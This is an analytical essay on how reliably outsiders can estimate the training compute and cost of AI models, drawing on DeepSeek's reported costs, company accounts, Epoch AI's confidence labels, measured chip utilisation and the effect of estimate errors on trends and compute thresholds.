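DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, included a cost in the technical report on its V3 model in December 2024. Training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, and

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

The chip-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 are credible. The model has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22% of what the chips could have done at their 8-bit peak, an ordinary result for this kind of model. The hourly price per chip is an assumption, and prices of $1.50 to $3 would give a cost of $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Since DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, the amortised cost may have been below this range.

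DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million has a K of 1 in Cottier's formula. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of creating the model and compared it with American companies' annual budgets.

Critics responded by pointing to company-wide spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American labs. Amodei had an interest as a competitor, and SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside. Neither claim contradicts DeepSeek's, because a company can own $1.6 billion of servers and use $5.6 million worth of their time on one run.

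The fair comparison for V3's final run is with other final runs at the same price per chip-hour. Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took 30.84 million chip-hours, which at $2 each comes to $62 million, about 11 times the cost of V3's run. That is a large difference, but far smaller than the thousandfold gap that appears when V3's run is compared with a company's whole budget. The total cost of the V3 project depends on K. If K is 3, the total is $17 million, but recent evidence from company accounts suggests that K may be several times higher.

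### What company accounts show

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024 from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The company spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the full $2 billion, which brings the total for research and development to $5 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and if it was not spread at all, $4 billion. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

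Epoch AI then estimated the rental cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and run length put the cost of its final run between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million. The estimates for all the final runs add up to roughly $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

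Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to report their research compute before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the cost of the models each company released. They calculated that cost much as Cottier had, but without a multiplier.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Spending per dollar of final runs |
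|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The MiniMax result is the least certain. Much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to 12%. Denain and Wu also give the utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside providers, so it excludes any research on the company's own machines.

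Only MiniMax's ratio falls within Cottier's interval of 2 to 5, and none is as low as 3. Cottier could still be right about GPT-3, because his K compares one project with its final run, whereas these ratios compare all of a company's research spending with the few runs that led to a released model. That spending includes basic research, synthetic data, models that were never released, and early work on future models. OpenAI's spending on research compute was expected to grow to around $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in a company growing that fast, a good part of each year's spending is for the next generation of models.

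The accounts are also in dollars, while Cottier defined K as a ratio of compute. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, its ratio of 10.4 in dollars would be 5.7 in FLOP. The dollar ratio is still the right one for estimating cost, since the developer pays for idle chips too.

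A K of 2 or 3 is therefore still reasonable for a team building one model from a known recipe, as Meta did with OPT-175B. A company at the front of the field spends closer to $8 to $10 for each dollar of final training. A ratio of 10 gives $56 million for DeepSeek-V3.

Denain and Wu suggest that followers should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's ratio fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

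### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published much larger figures in 2026, as it prepared to go public. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic updated the filing several times, including in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, so anyone copying a number from it should note the version.

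Anthropic's IPO filing gives the cost of serving customers but does not separate training from research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts that $2.38 billion and an estimated $640 million at most for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Outsiders cannot assign a part of this to a particular model because Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

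Sam McCandlish stated that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which allows a rough comparison. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. Four such runs in six months would cost $560 million, under a tenth of $5.93 billion. That share is similar to OpenAI's in 2024, but it relies on a guess at the number of runs and on the price of the H100, only one of several kinds of chip Anthropic uses. Anthropic may also have trained larger models in the same period.

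Even the rental price has become harder to assume. Anthropic reported an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 and blamed it mainly on $5 billion of compute secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That was about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic also has five-year leases from Broadcom for TPU equipment, with about $161 billion in rent, according to Tom's Hardware. It can't cancel them unless Broadcom defaults, so it carries much of an owner's risk without owning the chips. A single rate of $2 an hour may be too high for one part of Anthropic's compute and too low for another.

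## Which kinds of evidence have proved most and least reliable?

Cottier used standard margins of error for most of his estimates. His 90% intervals generally ran from 0.5 to 2 times the central figure for training compute, from 0.4 to 2.7 times for cost, and from 50% below to 50% above for core team size. The compute margin was Lennart Heim's rule of thumb for the spreadsheet Cottier had started from. Cottier thought the rule was based partly on a comparison in which two ways of calculating compute gave similar results. If so, the margin partly reflects how closely the two methods agreed, though both could still have been wrong.

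His cost margin is about the same as combining that factor of 2 with an independent factor of 1.9 for errors in price and utilisation, so it doesn't cover disagreement about which costs to count. He gave an interval of $5 million to $33 million for GPT-3's final run, but the amortised method he and his co-authors used two years later implies about $1.8 million.

Some estimates also relied partly on intuition. Cottier estimated that about 40% of a typical team worked on infrastructure. He calculated a 90% interval from the figures in his database, but thought it looked too narrow and widened it to 15–60%. He was more uncertain about whether his definition of an infrastructure engineer was useful.

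### How a record gets its label

Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of about 31). Staff choose the label by considering which parts of an estimate are uncertain and how much each could change the result.

- If the developer reported the figure, or reported every input to the calculation, the record is Confident.
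- If the only assumption is a utilisation between 30% and 50%, the record is still Confident. An estimator who picks 39% is wrong by at most a factor of 1.3, provided the true value lies in that range.
- Further ambiguity can make it Likely, as with the unreported number format of the medical model MedBERT.
- If nearly everything comes from plausible ranges for unreported inputs, as with GPT-4, it is Speculative.

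The boundaries are matters of judgement. MedBERT's fourfold uncertainty spans only a factor of two either side of the middle, which would fit within Confident. For Reflection's Beam, the assumption of 30–50% utilization is wrong. Its chips averaged 13% over the whole run, so a hardware estimate that assumed 39% would be three times too high, at the limit of the Confident label.

A record's label reflects its least certain entry, so an exact compute figure from the developer will look less reliable than it is if the dataset size is a guess.

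If Epoch AI's labels are accurate, about one in ten figures labeled "Confident" should be wrong by more than a factor of 3. Epoch AI's changelog does not help to test this, because its entries from June 2024 to July 2025 cover changes to the documentation, such as a new formula for power draw, and no corrections to individual models. Finding out how often Epoch AI has revised a figure would require comparing saved copies of the data.

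### Calculations checked against measurements

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) contains the comparison that Cottier thought Heim's rule was based on. Epoch AI took a few models whose papers gave enough detail and estimated each one's compute both by counting operations and from the hardware. The two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Papers that allow both calculations are unusually thorough, so the typical estimate is probably less accurate. A reader commenting on *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* suggested the harder test of comparing the estimates with exact values for models that someone could measure, such as EleutherAI's openly released GPT-J.

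The hardware method can be tested in a similar way with measurements from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which reports the speed that chips reached in training five large language models. Google measured its own four and OpenAI measured GPT-3. Epoch AI's 2022 article recommended assuming 30% utilisation for large language models, and the table shows how accurate estimates based on that assumption would have been.

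| Model | Chip | Measured share of peak speed | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate at 30% (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | TPU v3 | 37% | 4.05 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 19% too low |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 34% | 1.12 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 13% too low |
| GShard-600B | TPU v3 | 39% | 1.33 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 24% too low |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 28% | 8.22 × 10^22 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 7% too high |
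| GPT-3 | V100 | 20% | 3.14 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 53% too high |

All five errors are within Cottier's factor of two. The largest is for GPT-3, where assuming 40% utilisation would give an estimate twice the true figure. GShard-600B and Switch Transformer are sparse models like Beam, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why Beam's utilisation was so low. The rising peak speed of newer chips may matter more.

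The GPT-3 measurement also supports Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the final run. That estimate looked doubtful because it implies a utilisation of 17%, which is low by the usual standard, but OpenAI measured 20%. OpenAI's 10,000 chips ran for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours, which would cost $10.4 million at $2.93 an hour. The $12 million is therefore a good estimate of what the run would have cost to rent.

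Even a published measurement can be misquoted. Epoch AI's article cites Patterson and colleagues for a GPT-3 utilisation of 25%. Patterson and colleagues reported 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, which is 20% of the V100's peak, so someone probably misread the speed as a percentage.

Epoch AI's preference for counting operations is right for language models, where the formula is a single multiplication. For more complicated networks, a counting mistake can cause an enormous error, as it does in the article's worked example, a network that reads sequences of images. The article's table has the correct formula for the layer that filters each image, but the example squares the image's height and width, a mistake that remains in Epoch AI's current documentation. This gives 1.02 × 10^12 FLOP per image for a layer that needs 1.6 × 10^8. The published total is 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 700 times the correct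 figure of about 1.1 × 10^16.

A hardware estimate can't be wrong by a factor of 700 if the chip-hours are right, because utilisation has a limited range. Epoch AI thinks even a single chip is very unlikely to exceed 75%. Counting operations is therefore the better method, with the hardware estimate better used as a check, since a 700-fold error in the count would imply chips running at many times their peak speed. Checking would also have caught a simpler error by Cottier, who wrote that GPT-NeoX-20B had used roughly three times GPT-3's compute, when by his own figures it had used less than a third.

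Epoch AI tried several profilers, which are programs that record what a chip does as it works, and found that they miscounted some operations and ignored others. Tools that measured only the forward pass worked, but none it tried could reliably measure a full training step.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The largest documented error concerns carbon emissions, but its cause could affect any compute estimate. In 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that an automated search through thousands of network designs for a better translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of CO2. According to records from Google, which ran the search, the emissions were 3.2 tonnes, or 88 times less.

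Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, splits the error into two factors. The first, about 5, arose because Strubell and her co-authors had no access to Google's machines and assumed an older type of chip in an average American data centre. The second, 18.7, arose because they assumed that every test of a design was a full-size training run. Google's researchers had saved time by testing each design on a small version of the task and scaling up only the best. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that Google's original paper made the smaller task hard to notice.

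Patterson works for Google, which had an interest in a lower figure. But his co-authors included David So, who had helped run the search, and Strubell herself made suggestions on the 2021 paper. The explanation is also specific enough to check against the original search paper.

Later authors made the error much worse by treating the emissions of the whole search as those of training the model it found. According to Patterson, training that model took 120 chip-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of CO2. The emissions figure in circulation was about 120,000 times higher: the original estimate was too high by a factor of 88, and the misreading added a further factor of about 1,300. Many readers made the reverse mistake with DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million, taking the cost of one run for the cost of a whole project.

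Errors are far smaller when the estimator knows what ran, on which chip and where. Patterson and colleagues tested two online emissions calculators on the models they had measured. One gave results between 0.53 and 1.64 times the measured emissions, and the other between 0.91 and 2.42 times. Training Google's chatbot Meena emitted 96 tonnes. The paper introducing one of the calculators put the figure at 164 tonnes, while the calculator itself later gave 85.

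### An estimate that the developer later answered

Developers seldom publish a figure after outsiders have estimated it, but DeepSeek did so for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated the cost of this additional training.

The calculation multiplies the number of training steps (8,000) by the questions per step (1,024), the answers per question (64) and the average length of an answer (4,000 tokens), which gives about 2.1 trillion tokens. At 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training cost around $1 million, and considered the estimate about as likely to be too high as too low.

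Later that year DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The run used 512 H800 chips, and the figure excludes V3, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* explains. It therefore covers roughly the same work as Epoch AI's estimate, which was 3.4 times too high. An error of that size is just outside the range for the Confident label and well within the range for the Likely label.

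Epoch AI had identified the weakest input to its estimate in advance. DeepSeek's paper on R1 did not state the number of questions or answers per step, so Epoch AI took both from an earlier DeepSeek project and warned that 512 questions per step was also quite plausible. Using 512 would have halved the estimate, but it would still have been almost twice DeepSeek's figure.

Epoch AI had also cross-checked the $1 million figure by valuing the generated tokens at DeepSeek's customer prices. This gave $2.2 million at the full price and about $600,000 at a discount, which it considered roughly consistent. But the cross-check used the same 2 trillion tokens, so it couldn't reveal that the token count was wrong.

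DeepSeek's figure still supports Epoch AI's main conclusion that reinforcement learning cost DeepSeek much less than pretraining, and it makes the difference even larger.

### What Cottier says about his own evidence

Cottier wrote that much of his data was highly uncertain, with estimates often spanning an order of magnitude. He also acknowledged that he often generalised from a few cases in a narrow field, that a counterexample might overturn some of his conclusions, and that many of the main ones rested on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence.

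His intervals become wider the further a question is from what a developer publishes. The upper bound is 4 times the lower bound for training compute, about 7 times for the cost of a final run, 10 times for the budget a team would need to replicate GPT-3, and 18 times for the number of months by which GPT-3 brought forward other labs' work. The exception is team size, where the upper bound is only 3 times the lower bound, and that interval is probably too narrow. Published lists of contributors and the people who did the work gave very different impressions of who had built GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM.

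His confidence in particular claims follows a similar pattern. He was 90% sure that DeepMind's Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3, which he could check against a detailed paper. He was 70% sure that his model of how talent and budget trade off was accurate to within a factor of two in either direction. He was 65% sure of the claim about EleutherAI, which he drew from one interview, and 50% sure that HyperClova was at least as powerful as GPT-3, for which he had little more than a press release.

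He also told readers when he had made an estimate quickly. For example, he asked them to trust his cost estimate for the cheapest GPT-3 equivalent less than his others because he had spent less time on it. His interval of $0.12 million to $0.78 million still contains the corrected figure of about $0.5 million.

### The best evidence depends on the question

The table ranks the kinds of evidence for each question from most to least reliable. The ranking is a judgement based on cases where someone could compare a figure with a better one.

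| Rank | Training compute | Cost of a final run | Staffing and motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published parameters and tokens | The bill, or the hourly rate and hours charged | Logs and messages written during the project |
| 2 | The developer's stated total | Published chip-hours at a market price | The people who did the work |
| 3 | Chip-hours and utilisation | A compute figure converted into dollars | Lists of contributions in papers |
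| 4 | Test scores | A share of the company's accounts | Motives stated in papers and announcements |
| 5 | Leaks and unsourced lists | A reported sum of unclear scope | Outsiders' inferences |

The most reliable evidence for compute is a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Calculating compute from them requires no assumption about the hardware, and the result is usually within about 10% for a large dense model. The developer's own total is less reliable because it can include repeated arithmetic, as Meta's figure for OPT-175B seems to. Estimates from chip-hours were off by up to 53% in the test above, but by a factor of about three for Beam. Estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own test, and they become less accurate as developers learn to achieve the same scores with less compute.

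Leaks are the least reliable evidence because readers have no way to judge them, though some are accurate. The leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 may well give its compute to within a factor of two, but an unsourced list gave a figure for HyperClova about a tenth of Cottier's final one.

For cost, chip-hours are better evidence than parameters and tokens, because developers pay for the time a chip is in use, however much computation it does. For example, the parameters and tokens of Reflection's Beam give the correct pretraining compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At an assumed 40% utilisation, that converts to about 1.0 million chip-hours, but Reflection's cluster ran for 3.2 million, so the cost estimate would be less than a third of the true figure. Starting from the chip-hours and assuming the same utilisation would give nearly the right cost but about three times the true compute.

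Cost databases often have to start from compute figures. To estimate what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs, Epoch AI mostly took the FLOP figures in its own database and divided them by a chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation. When a FLOP figure was itself calculated from chip-hours, the utilisation cancels out only if both calculations use the same value. An estimator who multiplies by 40% to get FLOP and later divides by 20% to get dollars doubles the estimated cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warned about layering estimates in this way and said that true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

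Company accounts are the most reliable source for a company's total spending, but a poor one for the cost of a single model, because companies rarely say how they divided the money. Estimates of K, the multiplier that accounts for experiments before the final training run, are even less reliable. Patterson and colleagues wrote that nobody would be able to verify what papers claim about preliminary work, and hoped that developers would find rules of thumb instead. They cited one automated design project in which exploration used about as many resources as the final training, which would make K about 2.

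Interviews rank near the bottom as evidence for numbers but near the top for staffing, because a paper's list of contributions omits how much each person did, and a researcher who was there can supply it. For motives, records from the time are better than interviews because people wrote them before they knew how the project would turn out. EleutherAI's January 2021 announcement that it wanted to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, for example, did not require anyone to remember or justify a past decision. Insiders disagree about whether the group later stopped for lack of compute or by choice, and no document settles the question. Published accounts of motives rank lower because companies have reason to present their motives well. Outsiders' inferences rank lower still, since a company that could afford a model may not have wanted one.

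### Agreement between estimates can mislead

Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence when they share inputs, so it helps to check which inputs they have in common. For HyperClova, both calculations used the same token count, so they agreed whether or not that count was right. For Llama 3.1 405B, one calculation used parameters and tokens and the other used chip-hours, so they shared no inputs. Meta supplied both sets of numbers and could have invented them, but it would have had to make them consistent.

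Missing data can also affect estimates of whole trends. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, with 80% of its simulated results between 3.7 and 4.6. As a check, it multiplied the trends in chip speed (1.41-fold a year), number of chips (1.69) and training time (1.53). The product was 3.6, noticeably lower than 4.2, which Epoch AI attributes to different models lacking data on different factors. When it used only models with data on all three, it got 4.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2.

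That is reassuring about missing data, but less so about errors. Researchers often calculate a model's compute by multiplying these same three quantities by a utilisation rate, so any mistake in them would affect both trends.

### What a trend can tolerate

Most of these problems matter little to researchers who study trends. By early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had found a 10-billion-fold rise in training compute since 2010, so an error of a factor of two or three in a single entry hardly shows. Suppose a researcher has 50 models spread evenly over ten years, with random errors that are typically a factor of two. The estimated growth rate would typically be wrong by only about 3%, so 4.2-fold a year might come out as 4.1 or 4.3. If every entry were double the true value, the growth rate wouldn't change.

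Estimates of training compute can still give a reliable growth rate if their errors are random or constant, but not if the errors drift over time. Suppose the estimates are right in 2020 and gradually become three times too high by 2026. Growth of 4.2-fold a year would then look like 5.0-fold. Such drift is likely, because utilisation may be falling as chips get faster, and newer models reach a given test score with less compute.

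Errors in compute estimates for the newest models affect the slope of a trend line most, because those models lie at its end. For example, when Epoch AI compared Chinese models with others using data from January 2025, it had to infer the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their test scores. If all 11 estimates are too high, the trend line is too steep.

The choice of models can also change a trend more than errors in the entries do. Epoch AI's 2023 report found that training costs grew by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year for systems published between 2009 and 2022. Cottier and colleagues later found 2.4-fold annual growth for the largest runs between 2016 and 2023. Both results may be right for the models they cover, but over ten years the difference compounds to a factor of about 16.

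Comparing two developers requires much more accurate estimates. When training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a threefold error equals about nine months of growth. Estimates with that much error can show that one company's largest model is three years behind another's, but not that it is six months behind.

Precision matters most when deciding whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold. Epoch AI has counted the models above various levels of compute, and the first it estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Estimates of whether OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, also exceeded that level differ depending on whether they are based on test scores or hardware.

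The confidence labels can be used to calculate the probability that a model's training compute exceeded a threshold, assuming that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the estimate. Claude Opus 4, for example, is listed at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with that estimate has about a 73% chance of having exceeded 10^26 FLOP if its record is labelled Confident, 61% if Likely and 58% if Speculative. For a 95% chance, the estimate would have to be 3 × 10^26, 10^27 or 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP respectively.

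A developer can estimate its own training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so a company will be unsure whether it has crossed the threshold only if its estimate is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times that threshold.
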